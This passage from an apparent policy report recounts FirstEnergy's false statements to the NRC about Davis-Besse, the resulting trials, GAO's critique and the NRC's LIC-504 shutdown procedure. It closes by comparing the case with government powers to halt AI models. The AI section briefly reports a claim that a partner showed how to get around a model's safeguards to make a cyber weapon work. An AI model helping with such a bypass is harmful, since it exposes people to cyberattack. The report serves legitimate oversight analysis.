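The Inspector General left other investigators to determine whether FirstEnergy had told the NRC the truth in autumn 2001, and they concluded that it had not. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. A jury acquitted a third defendant, the contractor Rodney Cook.

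Geisen managed design engineering at Davis-Besse, Siemaszko was in charge of cleaning and inspecting the reactor head in 2000, and Cook put together the company's reply to the NRC's bulletin. The appeals court's opinion in Geisen's case gives the fullest account of what they wrote. The NRC (2010) filed that opinion in its own proceeding against him.

### What the letters said and what the tapes showed

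Prosecutors identified false statements in five letters that FirstEnergy sent between 4 September and 1 November 2001. The bulletin had asked what had blocked inspectors' view of the head. In the first letter, the company answered that the gap under the insulation, about two inches at its smallest, "does not impede visual inspection". The company also mentioned "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000 and said that workers had cleaned the head as far as possible.

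The letter left out that deposits had kept the camera out of five of the 18 openings that year. It also left out the acid that remained after the cleaning. A consultant who watched the tapes said this acid filled the gap up to the insulation in places.

When this letter failed to satisfy the NRC, the company made more specific claims. On 3 October Geisen told the staff by telephone that workers had inspected the entire head except for five or six nozzles. Eight days later he prepared a slide for a meeting, saying that tapes from 1998 or 2000 showed that no nozzle had the small deposits seen at Oconee. He realised after the meeting that the tapes did not cover every nozzle, and decided to correct the claim in later letters. He then asked Siemaszko to add the 1996 inspection to a table of nozzles, although Siemaszko had not seen the head that year.

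The company sent the table to the NRC on 17 October and again on 30 October. At the trial, a government expert, Melvin Holmberg, mapped the head and used the tapes to work out which nozzles had really been visible.

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said it had viewed | Nozzles visible, by Holmberg's count | Nozzles visible well enough to meet the bulletin's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
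| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The company had claimed only to have "viewed" the nozzles, so the last column does not directly contradict it. But its figures were too high even by that looser standard. For 2000, it claimed to have viewed almost twice as many nozzles as Holmberg found it had.

The 1996 figure mattered most to FirstEnergy's argument. The company reasoned that if the nozzles were free of leaks in 1996, no crack could have developed before that May. It calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, so the reactor could run until late 2003. But Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who directed the 1996 inspection, had reported at the time that he could inspect only 50 or 60 percent of the head. Radiation limits had restricted the inspection to an hour. Without a nearly complete inspection in 1996, FirstEnergy had no good reason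 to assume that any cracks had developed only since then.

FirstEnergy also sent photographs on 30 October, which Geisen's captions described as "representative" but which showed much less acid than the tapes did. One caption acknowledged a pile of acid near the top of the head in 1996 but said it had been "verified to not be active or wet", and so did not threaten the steel. According to the indictment, nobody had checked this. Geisen testified that he had relied on a conversation in which Siemaszko recalled what someone else had told him. The caption gave the NRC unfounded reassurance about corrosion, a danger its staff then left out of their risk estimate.

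### Who knew about the deposits

Several people at the plant knew that the inspections had been poor. In June 2001 Goyal wrote a memorandum, which Geisen approved, acknowledging that boric acid had impeded a detailed inspection of the nozzles the year before but still concluding that the next inspection could wait until 2002. Goyal had also sent e-mails urging Geisen and others to make cleaning the head a priority.

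Siemaszko wrote in his first draft of the September letter that workers had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure because of the acid visible on the tapes, and Siemaszko changed it to "majority" and then to 90 percent. Goyal was still uncomfortable with how the final letter described the inspections, but he signed the internal review sheet. Geisen also signed it, for himself and for his superior, Steve Moffitt.

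Yet Siemaszko had tried to get the head cleaned properly. In 2000 he placed a hold on the head that required action before the reactor restarted. Geisen lifted the hold on the grounds that workers would remove all the deposits before the restart, but they left some behind.

Managers had a strong motive to play down the problem. On 28 September 2001 the NRC urged the company to consider shutting down before the end of the year. Geisen later told an investigator that the call left the site's vice-president "very upset" and led to a burst of new work. Moffitt testified that an early shutdown would have had severe consequences for cost, fuel and morale. This helps explain why the company's claims grew stronger after its first letter failed, though it does not prove that anyone ordered employees to lie.

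### The company's penalties and the criminal trials

FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002. The NRC's Office of Investigations finished its report on 22 August 2003. *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production* (Hibey, McAleer and colleagues, 2006), which sought the full report, quoted its finding that investigators had not substantiated a wilful failure to trace the rust in the plant's filters and air coolers. That finding was separate from the question of whether anyone had misled the NRC about the inspections.

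In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million against FirstEnergy, the largest it had ever proposed, over the damage to the reactor head and the inaccurate information. On 20 January 2006 prosecutors announced the $28 million agreement with the company. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) called it a plea agreement, but the company avoided prosecution and so did not have to plead guilty.

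A grand jury had indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook the day before. Geisen and Cook stood trial together in Toledo in October 2007. After three days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Cook, and it eventually convicted Geisen on three of five counts (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*). One count covered concealment throughout the autumn, and two covered the letters of 30 October. The jury did not convict him over the letter of 17 October, even though that letter contained the same table of nozzles. The trial judge, David Katz, upheld the verdict but called it "a close case".

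On 1 May 2008 Katz sentenced Geisen to three years of probation. The sentence included four months of home confinement with electronic monitoring (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008), 200 hours of community service, a $7,500 fine, and a ban from the nuclear industry during his probation. Another Toledo jury convicted Siemaszko on 26 August 2008 (Department of Justice, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008).

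Siemaszko and Geisen both appealed, and both lost on 15 July 2010. In *United States v. Siemaszko*, Judge Julia Smith Gibbons (2010) found enough evidence to support Siemaszko's convictions on all three counts, and she reached the same conclusion about Geisen in a separate opinion. One of the three judges, Gilbert Merritt, wanted a new trial for Geisen. Goyal and three other employees had signed deferred prosecution agreements. The government had offered Geisen one too, but he refused because he would have had to admit deliberately causing false statements. Jurors heard about the government's negotiations with four of its witnesses but not about Geisen's refusal, which Merritt thought they might have taken as a sign of innocence.

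Geisen then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) opposed the request, and the Court did not take the case.

### Geisen's defence

Geisen admitted at his trial that the statements were false, but said he had not known this when he made them. He argued that he had relied in good faith on colleagues with first-hand knowledge and had not watched the inspection tapes in full. By this account, he was a careless manager working under pressure.

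The jury had evidence against this. John Martin, a former NRC investigator, testified from his handwritten notes that Geisen had told him in 2002 that he had viewed the tapes in August 2001. The evidence also included the June memorandum and the hold that Geisen had lifted. Prosecutors argued that even if Geisen had not watched the tapes, he had vouched for the inspections without any basis.

The judge therefore allowed the jury to convict Geisen if he had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false and had deliberately avoided finding out, but warned that carelessness or foolishness was not enough. The appeals court thought the evidence could support either actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance, but the verdict did not show which the jury had found.

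Geisen could also point out that the company had not hidden everything. The company told the NRC in its letter of 17 October that boric acid had obscured some nozzles in 2000. On 8 November Geisen took inspection tapes to the NRC and played them for its staff. When he could not explain what they showed, he arranged for Siemaszko to go through them with the staff six days later.

Allen Hiser, one of the NRC staff who watched the tapes on 8 November, recalled that Geisen held the remote control and skipped sections of the 1996 tape that showed large deposits. According to Hiser, Geisen played parts of the 1998 tape and none of the 2000 tape, telling the staff that "the 2000 tape is even worse". Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape. Hiser said he had no idea whether Geisen skipped those sections on purpose.

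A man who wanted to conceal the state of the head would be unlikely to volunteer that the latest tape was the worst. His remark gave the NRC a warning, but it was much vaguer than the pictures would have been, and it did not correct the captions and figures the company had already sent.

### The NRC's bans on Geisen and Siemaszko

On 4 January 2006, before any jury heard the case, NRC staff barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect. He had been working as an engineering supervisor at another plant. The staff concluded that he had known about the condition of the reactor head and the limits of the inspections (NRC, 2006).

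Geisen challenged the ban before a licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges within the NRC. The staff asked the board to wait for the criminal trial, but the board refused, and the Commission upheld its refusal. The board still did not rule until 28 August 2009, when a majority set aside the ban, more than three and a half years into its five-year term. The Commission upheld the ruling on 27 August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court had upheld Geisen's conviction.

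The two outcomes could differ because the staff had accused Geisen of actual knowledge, while the jury could convict him for deliberate ignorance. His conviction therefore did not establish the staff's charge, even though the staff's lawyers had said that both cases involved almost identical misstatements, and criminal guilt is normally harder to prove. The staff had asked the board to treat the matter as settled. The NRC later proposed extending its rule on deliberate misconduct to cover deliberate ignorance. It dropped that change in 2015, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*.

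Geisen claimed more than $250,000 in legal costs after winning. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), the board rejected the claim because the law on such awards did not cover his case, and because the staff's position had been "substantially justified" even though it failed. FirstEnergy had already agreed to pay for his lawyers. It had told him that his performance fell short but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct.

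Siemaszko's ban began in 2005 and also ran for five years. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006) shows that the staff based the ban on two internal plant records, a condition report and a work order, not on the letters to the agency. He settled, and the terms in the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* barred him from licensed work until April 2010. If he then took a job the NRC regulated, he had to explain why the agency should trust him.

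### Whether the NRC could rely on what it was told

In its May 2004 comments to GAO, the NRC argued that it "must rely heavily" on licensees for complete and accurate information, which the regulation 10 CFR 50.9 requires them to provide. It complained that GAO's draft report implied NRC staff should have known about the thick layer of acid on the head. It cited its own task force, which thought the NRC might have discovered the leaks and the damage a few months sooner with accurate information.

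GAO agreed that licensees had this duty and added the regulation to its report. But it replied that the NRC should not rely too heavily on licensees, and that the agency's own inspection programme showed the NRC knew it could not depend on their word alone.

The false statements mattered to the NRC's decision. In its acceptance letter of 4 December 2001, the NRC cited all of FirstEnergy's letters and said the company had given enough information to justify running the reactor until February. An honest description of the acid left on the head would have undermined the staff's reason for ignoring corrosion, and might have persuaded more staff members to vote for the order on 28 November.

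Prosecutors had to show only that the statements could have influenced the NRC, so the convictions do not prove that it would have issued the order had it known the truth. The staff drafted the order using FirstEnergy's inflated figures and still found the inspections too poor to rely on. The true figures would have strengthened the case for a shutdown, but the staff did not need them to justify one.

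The staff could also have checked more. When Hiser reviewed the same tapes in 2002, after the hole was found, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected". He could have seen this in November 2001 if the staff had insisted on watching the tapes in full, starting with the one from 2000. The NRC cannot independently verify everything licensees report, but here a company with a large financial interest was asking for extra time, the staff already doubted its evidence, and the best record of the head's condition was on a few videotapes.

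The threat of punishment was a weak substitute for checking. FirstEnergy's two penalties totaled about $33 million, roughly two or three times what 47 idle days might have cost it. Penalties of that size would deter a company only if it thought it would probably be caught. At Davis-Besse, the investigations that exposed the false statements began only after workers found the hole by chance.

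## The GAO report of 2004 and how shutdown decisions have been made since

GAO published its report in May 2004, two months after the NRC let Davis-Besse restart. GAO concluded that the NRC's process for deciding on the shutdown delay "lacks credibility", but also wrote that it did "not necessarily question the decision the agency made". GAO did not review the restart, and it left FirstEnergy's conduct to the investigators already examining it.

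The NRC could have reached a sound decision even if GAO's criticisms of its process were right. GAO objected that the NRC had borrowed guidance written for another purpose and applied it loosely. It also criticised the agency for demanding too much evidence before it would order a shutdown, relying on a flawed risk estimate and faulty evidence from the company, and keeping poor records.

GAO said it did not question the decision itself because the NRC had limited information at the time and no accident happened during the delay. The limited information is a fair excuse, at least where the staff could not have found out more by checking. The lack of an accident is a much weaker excuse, because even if the staff had underestimated the danger a thousandfold, the reactor would still have had a 99.5 percent chance of getting through the seven weeks without core damage.

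GAO made five recommendations. The NRC did not object to three of them, which were to work out what resources its reforms would need, to track over the long term whether the reforms worked, and to give decision-makers risk estimates with the assumptions and uncertainties stated and guidance on how far to rely on them. It refused the other two, which were to write specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant and to develop a method for assessing a licensee's safety culture, meaning how seriously its managers and workers take safety in practice.

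### Why the NRC's own review left the decision out

In 2002 the NRC set up a task force to draw lessons from Davis-Besse. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC rejected two because it thought existing procedures already covered them. GAO counted the 49 accepted recommendations as 51 because it split two of them into four. By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the 51, scheduled 23 more for completion by the end of 2005, and set no date for the remaining seven.

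None of the task force's 51 recommendations dealt with how the NRC should decide whether to shut a plant down. An NRC official on the task force told GAO that the group's job was to find out why nobody had prevented the corrosion, and that the Inspector General was already reviewing the shutdown decision. The task force did recommend that staff record their reasons for accepting a licensee's justification and check licensees' information more carefully.

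This sensibly avoided duplicating work, but neither review produced a method for making the next shutdown decision, because the Inspector General judged only what the staff had done in 2001.

GAO also doubted that the reforms would last. Three earlier task forces had studied problems at the South Texas, Millstone and Indian Point 2 plants, and all had found weaknesses in how the NRC trained inspectors and shared information. Because of the same weaknesses, the specialists at headquarters had not heard about the rust at Davis-Besse. NRC officials agreed that they needed a system for checking whether reforms had solved the underlying problem, but they had no plans to set one up.

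The NRC also had limited staff to carry out the reforms. More thorough inspections of reactor heads and of licensees' repair programmes would take at least 200 extra hours per reactor each year, while the agency's total inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The NRC also indefinitely postponed, for lack of resources, a study of how to estimate the risk from passive components such as the reactor head. The study was meant to address the weakness that had let the staff leave corrosion out of their 2001 risk estimate.

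### The two recommendations the NRC refused

In its reply to GAO, the NRC argued that its rules on shutdowns were already sufficient in the "vast majority of situations". Technical specifications and other requirements listed many conditions under which a plant had to shut down, and plants had often done so because of them. Occasionally the information was too scarce or unclear to decide under the rules, and the agency's most senior managers then decided after consulting their experts.

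GAO replied that this gave managers flexibility but not the structure, direction and accountability that such an important decision needed. It wanted the NRC to set out the steps to follow, the safety factors to consider, how much weight to give each, and how to judge the evidence. It was not asking for a formula that would turn a risk estimate into a shutdown order.

The NRC was right that nobody can write detailed rules for an unforeseen problem, but it can settle in advance who will decide, what they must consider and what they must write down. Davis-Besse was also the kind of unusual case that the NRC said its rules did not cover, so their success in ordinary cases was a poor reason to refuse guidance for unusual ones.

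The NRC had a stronger case on safety culture. It said that any assessment would be subjective, and that a regulator that got involved in a company's organisation would start doing the managers' job. It already inspected how licensees handled employees' concerns and whether workers felt free to raise safety problems. In 1998 the commissioners had considered several ways to assess management directly, but decided instead to judge managers by their plants' performance.

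GAO answered that it wanted the NRC to watch for signs of decline, not to tell companies how to organise themselves. It argued that a plant's measured performance might look good until something had already gone badly wrong. Canada, Finland, Sweden and other countries assessed safety culture or reviewed their operators' own assessments. This showed that regulators could attempt such assessments without taking over management of the plants, though it did not prove that the assessments could predict trouble.

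The NRC had also just inspected safety culture itself at Davis-Besse, along with FirstEnergy's efforts to improve it, before letting the plant restart. The company's own survey in November 2003 had found that about 17 percent of workers still thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. If the NRC could use such evidence to judge whether Davis-Besse was fit to run, subjectivity alone was not a convincing reason to ignore it at other plants.

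The NRC later changed its position, and in 2006 it revised its oversight process so that inspectors would consider whether weaknesses in safety culture had contributed to the problems they found. This was less than GAO had wanted, because inspectors still usually started from a problem that had already appeared.

### Compulsory inspections of reactor heads

The NRC had moved faster on reactor head inspections. In February 2003 it issued order EA-03-009, which required more extensive head inspections at all pressurized water reactors. It also gave its own inspectors temporary instructions for overseeing the work. In 2008 it replaced the order with permanent requirements in 10 CFR 50.55a. The weaker inspections that this regulation previously required had failed to reveal the cracks before 2001.

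Bulletin 2001-01 had let licensees explain why they should be allowed to delay inspections, but the 2003 order removed that option. The NRC issued the order without first proving that each of the other reactor vessel heads was leaking or corroded. However, companies could do the inspections during refuelling shutdowns, so the order required much less of them than a shutdown order would have required of FirstEnergy in December 2001.

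GAO judged in 2004 that the NRC's measures had made another case of extensive reactor vessel head corrosion unlikely soon. It was more worried that a different problem might arise at another plant, and that NRC staff would again have to decide how long a reactor could run with a danger they did not fully understand.

### How LIC-504 works

On 31 October 2005, less than 18 months after refusing to write shutdown guidance, the NRC issued a procedure, usually known as LIC-504, that did much of what GAO had asked. Staff tested it in an exercise in 2006, and the NRC adopted it for regular use in February 2007. The fifth revision, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), traces LIC-504 to GAO's recommendations on shutdown decisions and risk estimates.

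The procedure belongs to the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which Samuel Collins headed in 2001. Staff generally use it when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known hazard is more likely than previously thought, or when no other NRC process fits. Anyone in the office may propose an analysis, but a division director must approve it. The analysis team needs at least one expert on the problem and one qualified risk analyst.

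The team first asks whether the NRC must act immediately. It considers whether several safety barriers have deteriorated and whether the plant has lost much of its safety margin. There are also two numerical triggers: a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1,000 a year or more while the problem lasts, and a frequency of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more for a large early release of radioactive material.

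If the team thinks immediate action is necessary, it must tell managers promptly. The managers then use LIC-106, the office's procedure for issuing safety orders, or the NRC's enforcement manual, and they may cut the LIC-504 analysis short so that it does not delay a shutdown. If the team thinks the plant can keep running for now, it has one month to document why.

The team next checks whether the problem is too small to need much more work. The problem must add less than 1 in a million a year to the core damage frequency and less than 1 in 10 million a year to the frequency of a large early release. It must also have little effect on the plant's barriers and safety margins. If it meets these conditions, the team can stop after documenting its reasons, which it should do within three months. In 2020 the NRC raised both numerical limits tenfold to match its other guidance.

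For anything between these limits, the team compares possible responses. These can range from sending licensees a notice to ordering plants to shut down. The NRC provides three versions of this comparison:

| Approach | Responses compared | Time allowed to document the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | One or two, chosen by managers | 3 months |
| Standard | Several | 9 months |
| Detailed | Several, with a fuller record that outsiders can read | 1 year |

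The team judges each response against the five principles the staff used in 2001, which the NRC has adapted to urgent problems. In assessing safety margins, for instance, the team must consider how close a part is to failing as well as whether it meets the engineering code. If a plant is violating a regulation, the team can compare how long different responses would let the violation continue.

The team must also explain the uncertainties and main assumptions in its risk estimate. Decision-makers are warned about common errors of judgement, such as preferring to leave things as they are or looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. The team may recommend monitoring the plant afterwards, in case its assumptions prove wrong.

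Whoever makes the decision has to record the reasons in a memorandum. The final report should describe the problem and the responses considered, and name the people involved. This applies even if the NRC decides to do nothing.

LIC-504 does not specify how much weight each safety factor should have, which was an important part of what GAO had asked for. The NRC decided that the factors were too different to combine by a formal method, and concentrated on making sure decision-makers understood each one. Two officials can therefore still reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

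Although the procedure is detailed, the NRC describes it as an "optional input" to the procedure for safety orders, and the forms it supplies are also optional. The procedure also allows the NRC to consider a company's costs. In the simplified version, the NRC lists the "relative burden to licensees" among the factors that may be the key to a decision. The NRC can lawfully weigh that burden only when all the responses it is comparing provide adequate protection, a condition that was in dispute at Davis-Besse.

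### November 2001 under the later procedure

Under LIC-504, the staff's 2001 estimate would have been too low to trigger immediate action but too high to dismiss the problem. The table compares the main estimates, converted to the same unit, with the numerical limits. A result below 1 would count as very low, and one of about 1,000 or more would point to immediate action.

| Estimate for Davis-Besse | Added core damage frequency, per million years |
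|---|---|
| Bottom of the range in the staff's briefing slides of November 2001 | 1.1 |
| The NRC's 2004 figure, averaged over a year | 5 |
| FirstEnergy's frequency of nozzle ejection | 7 |
| The staff's main estimate | 54 |
| Top of the range in the staff's slides | 130 |
| The NRC's 2004 estimate for the reactor as workers found it | 6,000 |

Every estimate that excluded corrosion falls between the two limits. Strictly, the upper limit applies to the plant's total core damage frequency, but the estimates would stay between the limits even with the normal risk at Davis-Besse, between 40 and 66 per million years, added. The staff would have had to expect a nozzle ejection about every three years for ejections alone to reach the upper limit. Their estimate for a large early release, roughly 0.5 per million years, also falls between the limits.

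Under LIC-504, the later argument over averaging would have mattered less. When deciding whether to act immediately, the NRC now considers how high the risk rises while the problem lasts, so it would have used 54 rather than the averaged figure of 5. Both figures are above the very low limit, so either would have required the staff to compare responses.

The last row of the table includes the two defects in the emergency systems that FirstEnergy found after the shutdown. Had the staff known the reactor's real condition, the number would have supported an immediate shutdown. But nobody knew about the hole, and a procedure cannot account for a danger that the team has left out of its model. The NRC now warns teams that a model may omit the part of the plant that matters. Such a warning might have led somebody to ask why the model left out corrosion.

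The other tests for immediate action would probably not have changed the result. The staff thought one barrier had probably deteriorated, while the NRC's example of a serious loss of protection involves several barriers. A team would most likely then have compared a shutdown on 31 December with one on 16 February. It could still have chosen February, because LIC-504 sets no limit on the risk of an option in this middle range.

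If a team had started work on 28 November, it would have had until 28 December 2001 to document why the reactor did not need to shut down immediately. The NRC actually explained its decision in December 2002. The simplified approach would have allowed until the end of February to compare the two dates, and the final report would have named those involved.

An early record would also have shown disagreements that the later explanation left out. In its 2004 reply to GAO, the NRC said its December 2002 assessment had found all three barriers against a release "intact and reliable", but the staff's slides from November 2001 had described one of them as probably degraded. Someone who had to reconcile those statements in December 2001 might have asked for better evidence about the reactor head.

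The NRC also told GAO that the fifth principle, monitoring, was not relevant to a decision that lasted only six weeks. Under LIC-504, monitoring is one of the main protections against an uncertain estimate. A team looking for something to monitor at Davis-Besse could have asked the regional office what its inspectors were seeing, and might have learned about the rust in the air filters. But someone would have had to ask the right question, because regional staff take part only if their manager agrees.

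### Later cases

In 2013, the NRC used LIC-504 to decide whether unfinished work on flooding risks made it unsafe to restart the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, which was already shut down. The NRC let the plant restart that December. It was easier to be cautious here than at Davis-Besse, because Fort Calhoun would stay off until the agency was satisfied.

A 2018 case was closer to the one in 2001. Thermal sleeves, metal tubes inside the nozzles that carry the control rods, could wear out and fail. According to the NRC, the main question was whether plants needed to inspect them promptly or could wait until their planned shutdowns. The staff had faced almost the same choice with FirstEnergy, though the danger was different. The NRC did not order any reactor to stop early.

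In 2021 the staff used the procedure to decide whether the risk from high-energy arcing faults called for prompt action, longer-term action or both. These faults are violent electrical failures that can start fires and damage nearby safety equipment. The NRC imposed no new requirements, and in 2023 it sent licensees a notice about what it had learned.

Staff used LIC-504 to make real safety decisions in these cases. None of the cases ended in an order to shut down a running reactor against its owner's wishes, so they do not show whether LIC-504 would help the NRC issue one.

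The 2020 version of LIC-504 was due for renewal by 9 March 2025. The NRC does not seem to have published a later one, so LIC-504 is probably still in use.

### Executive Order 14300 and the changes since 2025

The NRC is meanwhile rewriting much of the regulatory system surrounding shutdown decisions. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and sets deadlines for its decisions, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC says the order also urges it to consider the broader benefits of nuclear innovation and to change its internal culture accordingly. The agency had already approved a new mission statement in January 2025.

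Most of the work so far concerns permission to build and run new reactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal that may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported a further proposal in September 2026 that also covers oversight. In October the NRC completed a rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the military.

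A rule published on 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for contested hearings, but the National Law Review noted that its new hearing tracks do not apply to enforcement cases. Inspections, staffing, outside advice and pressure on the agency's independence are therefore likely to affect a decision like the one in 2001 more than the rule does.

Supporters of the changes say the NRC has been too slow and expensive. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* named the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission among the supporters of the October rule. The NRC says it will still review every application independently and that companies must meet the same safety requirements as before. NRC staff have also proposed changes to inspections that they say would free time for matters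 more important to safety.

Critics fear that the NRC will give up some of its independence and skip necessary checks. According to FedScoop, opponents of the October rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. They argued that companies could bypass civilian oversight, that some of the evidence might be classified, and that the other departments accept different levels of risk. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks".

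The NRC hired 72 people and lost 357 in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026, which supports Crowell's concern about staff numbers. Reformers promise to cut unnecessary work, which could let a smaller staff still do good work, but an LIC-504 team depends on experienced specialists who can recognise what a risk model has left out.

The Davis-Besse case partly supports both sides on inspections. The regional office was short of people, so wasted effort harmed safety. But each warning sign at the plant looked minor at the time, and inspectors who focus only on what already seems significant may again miss several small signs of one large problem.

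The president has also gained more influence over the agency. Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, extended White House review of new regulations to independent agencies, and the NRC addressed that review in its October 2026 rule. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Supporters of presidential control argue that elected leaders should answer for what agencies do. Critics reply that commissioners who can lose their jobs may hesitate to make an unpopular safety decision. White House review covers regulations, not orders to individual plants, so dismissal is the more direct threat to a commissioner who wants to shut down a reactor.

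Neither executive order changes the law on cost. The 1987 appeals court ruling was based on the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend, so the NRC must still ensure adequate protection regardless of cost. But that standard leaves room for judgement, and officials who hear more often about the benefits of nuclear power may become more willing to decide that a few more weeks of operation are safe enough. Reformers would answer that officials who ignored those benefits were demanding more safety than the law required.

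Outside advice may also become harder to obtain. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had criticised the staff's risk estimate and pressed the NRC to assess safety culture. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that a rule of 17 November limits the committee to reviews that the NRC considers legally necessary. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

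The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected its mission to advise on new nuclear technologies, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would focus the members' expertise where it mattered most. The commissioners could still ask for a particular study, but the committee would lose its power to recommend new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. If the staff made another disputed decision about a running reactor, the committee could probably review it only if the commissioners, who oversee the staff, asked it to.

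## What the case implies for government orders to halt AI systems

The NRC had clear authority to stop Davis-Besse in 2001, but after spending ten weeks drafting an order it accepted a compromise. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter under an export-control law, which led to its two most capable models going offline within hours. In both cases officials suspected a danger they could not prove. Lawyers and researchers who write about AI orders mostly argue from other precedents, so the comparisons with Davis-Besse are this report's own inferences.

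### Who can order an AI model halted

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most explicit power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. This became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The measure is formally a request, but if a provider ignores it, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

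Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, so the threshold is clearer for the milder measure. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

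Systemic risk is a legal category for the most capable models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so Article 93 is a doubtful basis for stopping a training run. The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet.

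The United States has no comparable statute. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes President Trump's 2 June order for officials to set up a clearinghouse to screen some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But the White House made this review voluntary and said it was not imposing compulsory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Trump has since given a task force until early February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI.

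State law does little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to take a model off the market. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and reporting, and it does not take effect until January 2027.

Federal officials can still apply pressure. In June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The government can also stop buying from a company. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). This affected Anthropic's government contracts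 but not what it could sell to everyone else.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the requirement the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

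The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

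Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter's text and found the basis more doubtful. Commerce had relied partly on a rule about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country and identified no such use.

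There was also doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A company can export technology without shipping it, by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply may be that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

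Commerce relaxed the order for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and lifted it four days later. The export rules were a poor substitute for a power to stop unsafe models. They control who obtains a technology, so they would not have stopped an American from using the same flaw to attack the same targets. The restriction on foreigners became a general shutdown because Anthropic had difficulty identifying its users.

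### Inspecting a model while it runs

At Davis-Besse, workers could examine the nozzles properly only after the reactor stopped, and the NRC staff believed they needed proof of a leak to allege a violation. AI regulators are better placed because testers can examine a running model, or a separate copy, without interrupting anyone's use. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code.

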